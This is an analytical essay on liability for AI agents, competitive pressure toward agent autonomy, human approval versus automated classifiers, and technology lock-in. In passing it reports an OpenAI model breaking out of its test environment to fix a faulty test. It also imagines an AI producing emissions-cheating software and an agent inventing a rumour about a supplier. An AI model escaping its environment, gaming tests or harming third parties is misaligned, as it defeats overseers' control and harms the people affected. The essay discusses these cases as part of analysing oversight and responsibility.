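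Johnson expected this outcome, but the case is weak evidence. An employee argued it for Air Canada, and the airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The ruling does not show that the chatbot had learned its answer or that the answer was hard to predict, so the case may not have involved the kind of machine that worried Matthias. A chatbot that only answers questions is also not an AI agent. The ruling does support Johnson's claim that courts would extend existing law. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental development of rules that previously covered pre-programmed tools.

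California then barred this excuse by statute. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), written for legislators before the vote, cited the Air Canada case as an attempt at this argument but found no defendant who had won with it, so the legislature acted before the argument was known to have worked. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell defended the law in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) by saying that AI had already "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, and according to the law firm Baker Botts the statute took effect on 1 January 2026.

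The bill's history resembles the negotiations that Johnson describes. Two child-safety groups sponsored it, and trade unions and consumer lawyers supported it. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood its purpose but feared it would keep out evidence about what had caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and who else was at fault. A late amendment made clear that defendants could still present other defences and evidence of other people's fault. This history only partly supports Klein and Kleinman's claim that organised producers usually have more influence than customers. The industry groups could not stop the bill, but the final text addresses much of their stated concern.

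The European Union has relied more on strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, so the maker of a defective AI system can owe compensation even if it was not careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of an order that a shopping agent placed by mistake. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet used it against the maker of an agent. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. Most claims about carelessness are therefore still left to national law.

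Johnson's forecast about liability has therefore held so far. It was a fairly safe forecast, because legal systems rarely abandon a basic principle within ten years. Johnson cites Peter Asaro, who had shown how product liability, the law of agency and criminal law might each apply to learning machines. A lawyer could have made the same forecast from precedent, without any knowledge of constructivism. The sociology adds an account of how the rules would come about, through a contest among groups with different interests, and the history of the Californian bill fits that account well.

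### Can anyone exercise the control that liability presumes?

The Californian statute leaves room for part of Matthias's argument. A developer can no longer claim that the agent did the harm by itself, but can still claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to get a better price, and the agent invents a damaging rumour about a supplier. The supplier sues the developer for negligence, and the developer shows that it tested the agent carefully and never saw anything similar. If the court accepts that the harm was unforeseeable, and no other defendant was careless, the supplier bears the loss.

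This excuse should weaken as people gain experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and was surprised by how fast it spread. People could reasonably disagree at the time about whether releasing it was negligent, but nobody would accept the same excuse today. If agents follow this pattern, developers will escape liability mainly for new kinds of harm, and each well-publicised incident will make the next one easier to foresee. But agents whose abilities change every few months may keep producing new kinds of harm.

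It is also unclear whether operators can control their agents. In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017), Johnson and Noorman write that the operator of an autonomous aircraft must be in a position to exercise responsibility, which means continuously knowing and understanding the aircraft's status. People often fail to meet this condition even with simpler machines. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after mistaking it for a military aircraft. Two nearby ships had identified the airliner correctly but did not object, because their captains assumed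 that the *Vincennes* had better information from its automated defence system.

Users now hand over many more decisions to agents. Anthropic found that experienced users of its programming agent often stop approving each action and interrupt it instead. Interrupting is a form of control, but it depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. Matthias anticipated this difficulty when he wrote that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have a competent human checking its decisions.

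Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, find the same problem in medicine. They point out that accountability presumes people can judge the consequences of using a technology and control its use accordingly. Their example, a composite of observations from two research projects, is a boy who washes his hands compulsively and is offered a wristband that detects stress. His therapists would rely on the wristband during the week, when they cannot see him. They understand little about how it processes the sensor data, and they depend on his parents and on technicians to make it work. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility belongs to the whole network rather than to any one member. That may be accurate, but it does not identify whom an injured patient could sue.

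The Californian statute has a related weakness. It denies the excuse to developers, to firms that modify an AI system and to users, but it sets no rule for how they should share the loss. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which several people contribute to a harm but none does enough to be clearly to blame. Card companies, retailers and the makers of shopping agents are now negotiating over a commercial version of this problem.

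Even if no operator has full control, there may be good reasons to hold somebody responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, treat responsibility as a way of motivating people, and want to place it on those who can make harm less likely. Their example is the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during tests. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine that the company had instead told an AI to pass the test without making the car more expensive, and had got the same illegal software. They would not blame the AI, because they think it has no intentions. They would ask what the managers had in mind when they set the goal, and whether the people who built the AI had thought about illegal solutions.

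In 2018 this example was hypothetical, but programming agents now routinely receive a goal and write the code to reach it. The example also shows the limits of the argument from motivation. Liability encourages the managers to set clearer limits and the developers to test for cheating. It does less good when it falls on someone who can't inspect or change the agent, such as a small business that rents one, because they can only buy insurance or stop using the agent.

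Champagne and Tonkens offer another reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call a "blank check". If the commander has agreed to this freely, Sparrow's complaint about unfair punishment is much weaker. A company that sells agents could make a similar promise to its customers. But the promise only settles who will pay or be punished afterwards, and doesn't give anyone more control over the machine.

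### Does "it depends on human choices" rule anything out?

Johnson's main conclusion, that people choose who answers for what AI agents do, is not a prediction by her own definition. It has the same weakness as SCOT, because it fits whether courts make companies pay for what their agents do or excuse them. Johnson says in advance how she would explain the second outcome, which is that some groups pushed for a gap in responsibility, persuaded others and "won the day".

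Johnson's conclusion holds up better as a claim about causes. Matthias thought the gap followed from how learning machines work. If he was right, countries that use the same machines should face much the same gap, and it should grow as the machines improve. If Johnson is right, the rules can differ between countries that use identical machines, and can change while the machines stay the same. The evidence so far favours Johnson. Developers in California lost a defence on 1 January 2026 although their models had not changed, and a model sold in Europe will soon face product rules that may not apply elsewhere. Her view would be weakened if countries with very different laws and politics all began to excuse developers as agents became more capable.

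This defence covers the rules about who pays, but not Johnson's claim that designers can make agents transparent and keep them under human control if people want them to. Whether designers can do so while keeping the agents useful depends on engineering and on how much a human supervisor can attend to, and no agreement among interested groups can guarantee success. If it proves impossible, people will face the choice Matthias described between giving up such machines and using them without adequate control. Legislators could still decide who should pay for damage, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that some person or company will be liable for an agent's actions without knowing whether anyone will be able to prevent them.

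## Does competition leave room for choice about how autonomous agents are?

Suppose one company sells a programming agent that asks before every risky step, and a rival sells one that works overnight without asking. If customers get more done with the rival's agent, the cautious company must copy it or lose business, whatever its engineers, lawyers and critics had agreed. The bargaining that Johnson describes might then determine only the details of the design, or how long the cautious design lasts.

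### How competition could decide a design

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a version of this argument in a 2015 article. He had begun a doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for constructivism, hoping to explain long trends such as the steady improvement of computer chips. He recalled in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the department told him technological determinism was a straw man that no serious scholar defended. Dafoe responded by distinguishing several claims that were all called technological determinism.

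One claim is that people pursue political aims through design, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Few constructivists would object to that. Another is Hughes's idea of momentum, in which money already spent keeps a system on its course. Langdon Winner suggested that societies drift from one unintended consequence to the next, so that neither a plan nor an inner logic determines where they end up. The strongest claim is that technology follows long trends regardless of who is in charge. Only this last claim would let a forecaster mostly ignore the negotiations.

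Dafoe thinks constructivists and determinists can both be right, because they work at different scales. Constructivists study particular meetings and prototypes, where they see people making decisions, while determinists compare centuries and see trends that nobody decided on. He compares the determinist to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon before anyone can explain why. Experts on wind and waves could fairly ask for an explanation, but they would be wrong to dismiss the pattern for lack of one. By the same reasoning about scale, a constructivist may better predict whether one shopping agent will ask for approval next year, and a determinist may better predict how much agents in general will do unsupervised in thirty years.

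Dafoe's explanation is military and economic competition, which works in four steps:

1. On a small scale, a group can build whatever it likes for its own reasons.
2. To keep a design going and spread it, the group needs money and materials, and it must not provoke too much opposition.
3. Another group adopts a different design and gains wealth or military strength from it.
4. The first group adopts that design too, or gradually loses its resources to the group that did.

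Historians of technology often say that a new technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

The fourth step seldom has to happen, because people anticipate it and adapt. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection and compares it to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aircraft. A company that drops a confirmation screen because it fears losing customers to a rival has responded to competition, even if it never lost any. This makes the theory harder to test, because an outsider sees only managers who believe they have no choice, and Dafoe concedes that their ideology could explain their behavior equally well.

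Dafoe therefore looked for a case in which the pressure visibly came from outside. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gunmakers together under its control and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says Japan lost the technology, which is too strong, since many villagers kept guns to protect their crops. But Japan did fall far behind Europe in weapons, and for two centuries it could do so safely, partly because the sea made it hard to invade. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within about fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

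The case supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also shows that a choice can last two hundred years. How long a choice lasts depends on how large a competitive disadvantage it creates. Suppose agents that never ask for approval have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to those of agents that do ask rises 10% a year. They would need about 48 years to reach half the market. If the ratio doubled every year, they would need fewer than seven. A forecaster who knows only which kind of agent competition favors can't tell whether the shift will take years or decades.

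### Tools or agents?

Researchers argued about whether competition would decide the design of advanced AI long before anyone could buy a useful agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of task. Karnofsky objected that it assumed AGI would be an agent. He thought the default picture should be a tool like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide.

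His reason was how people write software. A program first calculates which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the data it has. A tool then displays the answer, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action. Practically all software in 2012 could run as a tool. Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. That is a reasonable policy, but it doesn't show that such developers would be rare.

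In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that autonomous agents would be common, because people want results and good advice is only a substitute. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the work. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, even an infinitely fast AI can make the job at most 1/*h* times faster. The incentive to remove people therefore grows as the AI gets faster. For example, suppose a job takes 100 minutes, including 10 for human review. If the AI cuts its own 90 minutes to 10, the review takes half the remaining time, and removing it would double the speed.

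Gwern expected human checks to lose their value as well. In "advanced chess", people teamed up with chess programs, and at first the people contributed a lot. By about 2007, the people were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern's other argument was that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to calculate and when to look something up should learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. Gwern also gave a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It is also only about performance, and a buyer who can't tell in advance which agents have learned this may sensibly pay for a tool that can't act.

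Gwern forecast that people would systematically prefer agents unless they were considerably worse. Regulation and fear of disasters might slow or even stop their adoption, "but the pressure will always be there." This qualification makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, though the claim about preferences can be checked.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the premise, shared by the other two, that advanced AI would be one system of either kind. He started from the observation that companies develop and sell AI products for particular tasks, and can automate the research that produces new ones. He argued that a growing collection of such services could eventually do everything people expected of AGI, including improving AI, without any single agent that pursued its own goals. Agents would be one class of product among many. One objection is that someone who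 just wants to get rich has little use for a collection of services, and would pay well for one agent that could find opportunities and act on them.

### What happened to the forecasts

Gwern's forecast has been most accurate about the general direction. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. People also leave agents alone for longer. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, the median turn in Claude Code (the stretch of work between messages from the user) stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The Decoder pointed out in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that this increase was steady across model releases. If better models alone had caused it, turn length should have jumped at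 each release.

Human approval has followed the course Gwern described. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making approval of each action the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. An automated classifier now checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons. Users had been approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began in a mode that skipped them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped only about 5%. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

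Neither the artificial test environment nor Anthropic's interest in people using its agent for longer is likely to explain such a large gap, although the testers might have taken more care with their own files. The decline over a session is also what one would expect if people stop reading the requests.

But the design that replaced constant approval is still supervised. The classifier blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside website, and after it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's Codex also has a mode that reviews actions automatically. Gwern had argued that people would drop out of the process. They have dropped out of many steps, but the two companies replaced them with automated checks, a design that neither Gwern nor Karnofsky gave much attention.

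Business customers got different terms. Anthropic left the new mode optional for large organisations at first, to give their administrators time to review it, and promised to notify them before changing the default. This fits Klein and Kleinman's view that organised groups have more influence over a design than scattered customers, although these customers mainly obtained a delay.

Karnofsky's picture has been less accurate, at least as a description of what companies sell. He was right that programmers can separate calculation from action, but that makes action as easy to add as to leave out. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, goes further and denies that engineers can choose. It argues that training an AI to be more effective also makes it behave more like an agent, and cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. That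 is a reason to doubt that a system will stay a tool just because its makers call it one, but they can still withhold a credit card or an internet connection.

Some evidence also supports Karnofsky. When Claude Code shows users a plan before it starts, they reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. These plans are close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool, and users evidently look at them.

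Gwern expected passively trained systems to fall behind in intelligence, and the record is mixed. Language models acquired most of their knowledge passively, by predicting fixed collections of text. Developers then added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results, and today's agents depend on both kinds of training.

Drexler correctly expected a market full of products for particular jobs, and the classifier that checks another model's actions is a good example of a separate service. He was also right that AI could become very capable without a single agent in charge. But he underestimated the role of agents. The products are also less specialised than his account suggests, since nearly all the agents in the 2025 Index run on three families of general models.

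### How much variety remains?

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, found that developers doing the same work give their agents different amounts of autonomy, which suggests that competition had not yet fixed the right amount. Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities on a scale from close supervision to independent work. The share who gave one of the two highest ratings ranged from 34% for planning to 53% for testing. Differences between developers were much larger than the average differences between activities. About 70% of the variation came from neither source, and might reflect individual habits with particular tasks or measurement error. The ratings are self-reported, and the products were changing quickly at the time, so developers may yet converge.

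Designs also vary between kinds of product. Staufer and colleagues placed browser agents in the top two of five levels of autonomy, where the user mostly approves or observes, and found that most agents could operate at several levels. Of the 30 agents, 20 had documentation describing a way to pause or stop them, and five did not let users easily intervene after sending a request. Companies competing for similar customers with similar models had therefore not settled on one design.

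It is harder to say whether companies have built the fully autonomous agents that Mitchell and colleagues wanted nobody to build. Their highest level of autonomy is a system that writes and runs new code, which programming agents now do routinely. But they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code beyond limits that people set in advance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and tests, still states that fully autonomous agents are not in operation. Programming agents can reach the highest level without being fully autonomous in this sense, because spending caps, classifiers and stop buttons are limits set in advance. In practice, companies and their critics are arguing about how tight the limits should be.

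Mitchell and colleagues expect more autonomy to bring more risk, partly because a model's errors carry over from one step to the next and an outsider who hijacks an agent can use whatever access it has. Anthropic's experiment complicates their case because users who had to approve every action formally had more control, yet let through most of the dangerous commands. An automated check should be compared with people's actual attention, which may be very limited. The result would be different where people are more attentive, as they seem to be with plans. Mitchell and colleagues' preference for semi-autonomous systems could still be justified if designers required human approval only for a few important decisions.

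### Can people agree to hold back?

Governments have sometimes acted together to restrain a technology. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banned them in 1972. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had come to rely on them. These cases show that competition doesn't always prevent restraint, but they were relatively easy, since a state with missiles and nuclear bombs lost little by giving up either weapon. Even so, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty. Restraining autonomous agents would probably be harder, because they bring their users everyday commercial benefits and outsiders can't easily see how a company has configured the agents it uses internally.

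In 2026, people inside the AI companies asked for restraint. More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose legislation that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. At the end of that month, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards.

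None of these proposals had legal force by early December. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further by pausing advanced AI development. Reason noted in November that Congress had not passed it.

Most of the proposals concern how fast AI improves, and they would leave companies free to decide whether a shopping agent asks before it pays. Still, executives who want a rule for everyone are acting as if restraint by one company would only help its rivals, which is what Dafoe's mechanism predicts. They are also acting as if competitors could agree on restraint that would be too risky for any one of them alone. They may expect to benefit from such a rule, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. A binding agreement that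 survived a serious commercial temptation to break it would be much better evidence than the proposals that competitors can choose restraint collectively.

People who consider such agreements hopeless often treat highly autonomous AI as inevitable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace that belief to assumptions about history that expertise in computer science cannot establish. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, from "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, while weak ones think it is only likely. They say the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technical progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stall.

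Competition became another assumption in this tradition. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a radical transformation was coming, and thought it did not matter which technical process caused it. Ten years later he added that people would compete to build superintelligent machines because they had so much to gain. As Fisher and Severini point out, this is a claim about human society. A specialist in neural networks has no special authority on social questions such as whether governments can enforce a treaty.

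Fisher and Severini are just as critical of skeptics who replace one curve with another. One such skeptic, Theodore Modis, holds that growth under competition levels off. In 2005 he fitted a curve to internet use and forecast that it would settle at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. Modis had warned that his forecast was only notional.

Dafoe offers a mechanism, and one can check whether its steps are occurring in a particular market. This history doesn't refute him, but it does count against moving from "competition favours agents that need less approval" to "nobody can prevent them", which requires further assumptions about politics. Progress in AI since January 2025 has weakened the case of many skeptics, but it has barely changed the support for those political assumptions. People who believe that a design is inevitable may also help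 to bring it about by racing to build it first.

### When competition narrows the choice

Competition should quickly narrow the range of designs when one design has a large advantage, customers can see that advantage, and they can easily switch products. Programming agents meet all three conditions. Developers notice every interruption, can often test the code or restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, and can easily install a rival product. A forecaster could be fairly confident that by the end of 2028 no leading programming agent will ask for approval of each action by default. How many automated checks these agents will have, and how strict the checks will be, is much less certain because customers rarely notice a check until it fails.

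Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that states can survive with many different policies, but that few policies will keep a state among the great powers. The same may be true of companies. A small firm can probably survive by selling cautious agents to hospitals, whereas a firm that wants the best-selling agent has to match what most customers prefer. Forecasts should therefore be more deterministic about market leaders than about the whole market.

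Several designs can last where autonomy has only a small advantage or where someone has to pay for the agent's mistakes. A confirmation screen adds a few seconds to the purchase of a $900 laptop, and many buyers will want it. A provider that has to pay for wrong orders also has a reason to keep the screen. Customers who want different things can also support different products, as they did when manufacturers sold one kind of bicycle to racers and another to nervous riders.

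A common rule can protect a less competitive design if it binds all the serious competitors and somebody can detect cheating. An inspector could simply place orders through shopping agents to see whether they ask for approval. Checking how much autonomy a laboratory gives the agents that do its research would be far harder, and the pressure to use fewer human checks is probably strongest there.

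## When does a design become hard to change, and can the winner be predicted?

Competition can narrow the range of designs because one serves customers better or because one is already popular. A retailer that wants to sell to shopping agents will support the payment format that most agents use, even if its engineers prefer another. Each retailer that does so gives the next one a stronger reason to follow. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It can end in lock-in, where switching away from an established design is so hard that almost no one will do it.

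### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

The standard model of how a design becomes hard to change comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined two technologies competing to replace an obsolete one. The final version of the paper appeared in 1989.

Adopters arrive one at a time. Each picks the technology that is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Both types also gain from every earlier adoption of the technology they choose. Suppose an adopter's own preference is worth 4.75 and each earlier adoption adds 0.5. The payoffs are then:

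| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 4.75 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |
| S-type | 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 4.75 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |

At first, R-types choose A and S-types choose B. S-types start choosing A when half of A's lead exceeds 4.75, which first happens when A is 10 adoptions ahead. From then on both types choose A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets 10 ahead. Arthur calls these two points absorbing barriers.

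Arthur's observer knows all these figures but not the order in which people will arrive, so to the observer each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If A leads by *k*, its chance of winning is the average of its chances at *k* − 1 and *k* + 1. The chance therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at one barrier to 1 at the other, and equals (10 + *k*)/20. The average number of further adoptions before lock-in is 100 − *k*². This formula gives zero at both barriers and, at every lead between them, one more than the average of the values at *k* − 1 and *k* + 1, because moving to either of those leads takes one adoption.

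| A's lead (*k*) | A's chance of winning | Average further adoptions before lock-in | Payment that would make the next R-type choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | just over 4.75 |
| 3 | 65% | 91 | just over 6.25 |
| 6 | 80% | 64 | just over 7.75 |
| 9 | 95% | 19 | just over 9.25 |

Before anyone has adopted either technology, A and B are equally likely to win. If the first six adopters are all R-types, which has a one in 64 chance of happening, A's chance of winning rises to 80%, even though neither technology has changed. A's lead makes the outcome both easier to predict and more expensive to change. The cost keeps growing after lock-in. When A first gets 10 adoptions ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.25 to everyone who chooses B would win back the S-types. A hundred adoptions later, the subsidy would have to exceed 50.

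Arthur concluded that a market like this can settle on the worse technology even if every adopter chooses sensibly, and that complete knowledge of people's preferences may not reveal the winner. But his observer can predict, before anyone has adopted anything, that one technology will take the whole market, probably within a few hundred adoptions. Closure, the sociologists' term for the end of a dispute, is easier to forecast here than the winning design.

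The coin toss also depends on the two groups being equally large. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix on the mathematics, gives a formula for unequal groups. It implies that if 55% of arrivals prefer A, A's chance of winning from a level start is about 88%, and if 60% prefer it, about 98%. A forecaster who can identify and count the relevant social groups therefore knows a lot about which design will win. This helps less when people depend heavily on one another's choices. If each earlier adoption adds 2 instead of 0.5, a lead of 3 is enough to win, and the 55% majority wins only about 65% of the time because a few early arrivals can decide the outcome.

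Arthur's model leaves out much that happens in real markets. Nobody in it owns a technology or can cut its price, and adopters cannot delay their choice or use both technologies. Arthur also points out that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s, one more efficient and the other able to handle a wider range of cotton.

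### Acting before anyone knows enough

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and customers have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission from the early years of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

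Collingridge's dilemma is about not knowing a technology's consequences, whereas Arthur's observer doesn't know only which technology will win. In practice, people tend to learn both from widespread use, when it is late to act on either. The table suggests that a forecast is most useful at an intermediate lead, such as 6, where the forecaster can do much better than guess and a determined sponsor of B still has a chance.

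Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. For instance, a company might pay a little extra to support two formats for connecting its agents to tools, so that it can drop one later. Arthur considered a more active policy, in which a government pays people to explore promising technologies that have fallen behind. He warned that subsidies meant to keep two competing technologies in balance are hard to set at the right level, since one that is too small achieves nothing and one that is too large may drive out the leader.

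### Did the typewriter market get stuck?

Arthur's examples of lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard. In the early 1870s Christopher Sholes arranged the keys so that the typewriter's bars came from different directions on most words and jammed less often. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned to use them and schools taught the layout. Arthur reported that August Dvorak's rival keyboard, introduced in 1932, was supposedly 35% faster.

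The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example of a design that is hard to change in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had, and offices wanted machines that typists could use, so neither had a reason to switch first. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that the faster typing on the Dvorak layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

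Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Dvorak, who owned the patent, was serving in the Navy as an expert on time-and-motion studies and may have been involved in the experiments. In a 1956 study for the US government, Earle Strong found that typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. With further practice, they improved more slowly than typists who practised on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias, but most later ergonomic research put the Dvorak layout's advantage at a few percent.

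Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that if a much better design exists, somebody can profit by helping people switch to it. A typewriter maker could have offered free training, and a large employer could have retrained its own staff. Lock-in should therefore protect slightly worse designs far more often than much worse ones.

That seems right for keyboards, where one office could have switched on its own. It is less convincing where a switch is useless unless many organisations make it together. The dispute is about whether QWERTY was a mistake, but a forecaster only needs to know whether it would last, and it has lasted even on touchscreens, which have no typebars to jam.

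### Running history eight times

Historians see each market only once, so they can't tell how much luck was involved. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by creating several copies of the same market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

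The researchers assigned some participants to a group that saw only the names of songs and bands, and measured each song's quality by its share of that group's downloads. They assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group. The same song's popularity also varied between worlds, although the participants were interchangeable. Watts later gave the example in *The New York Times* of a song that ranked 26th on quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

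In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and success became more unequal and less predictable. Part of this may be because people try whatever is at the top of a list, whether or not they care about its popularity. An app store or search engine that ranks agents by popularity would produce both this effect of position and the effect of popularity itself, so the distinction matters little to a forecaster.

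The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs of middling quality could have almost any level of success. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers secretly reversed the popularity ranking. Most songs that falsely appeared popular then became popular.

The experiments show how imitation magnifies early luck, but they don't show lock-in, because songs are free, a listener can download several, and one person's choice does not make a song more useful to the next person. In a market with those features, forecasters can rule out poor designs more confidently than they can predict which of the good ones will win.

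### Dominant designs

In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman looked for regularities in the histories of the cement, glass and minicomputer industries, covering most of a century for the first two. They called a design dominant if it took more than half of new sales or installations and kept at least that share for four years.

Unless patents interfered, a single dominant design generally emerged after a technical breakthrough. The first version of the breakthrough never became the dominant design. The winning design also performed below the best that engineers could achieve at the time, and sales always peaked after it emerged. Most technical progress happened while designs were still competing. How long they competed depended partly on whether the breakthrough built on firms' existing skills or made those skills useless.

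Three industries are too few to establish a general rule, and this measure can't confirm that a design is dominant until four years have passed. Still, the findings are evidence against predicting that the first successful product, or the most advanced one, will become the dominant design.

The chat assistant is the obvious candidate for a dominant design among agents. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, and its text box became the way most people know language models. OpenAI and its rivals later added agent functions to the same interface. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues classed 12 of the 30 agents they studied as chat applications, 13 as business platforms and five as browser agents. Users operated 14 of the 30 mainly by chat. Other forms had therefore survived. The figures count products rather than sales, so they can't establish whether chat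 meets Anderson and Tushman's threshold for a dominant design.

The form matters because it affects how much an agent does by itself. An assistant that works in turns stops after each set of actions and waits for the next message. On many business platforms, people lay out a workflow on a visual canvas in advance, and the finished agent runs without them. Chat can also hide a change in autonomy. ChatGPT Agent takes both questions and requests to act on websites through the same text box, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

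Chat will probably last longer as a way of giving instructions than as a way of working. People know how to use it, so a company that wants to attract them has little reason to teach them something else. At the end of 2028, most general-purpose agents for consumers will probably still take their first instruction through a chat box, but most will probably also be able to start work later without a new message. The spinning machines are a better guide here than QWERTY because different designs suit different jobs and a user loses little by having two.

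### Who controls the connections between agents?

Connection standards fit Arthur's model more closely, since their value depends directly on how many others use them. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, in November 2024, and most leading agents soon supported it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times the number at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so downloads don't measure the number of users.

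That month the maintainers replaced the core of the protocol. Previously, an agent opened a session with a particular server, which kept a record of the session and had to handle the agent's later requests. Jaiswal explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that this suited a program on a single computer but caused trouble for large services, which spread requests over many interchangeable servers. In the new version, every request carries all the information needed to answer it. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the work this created for advertising firms.

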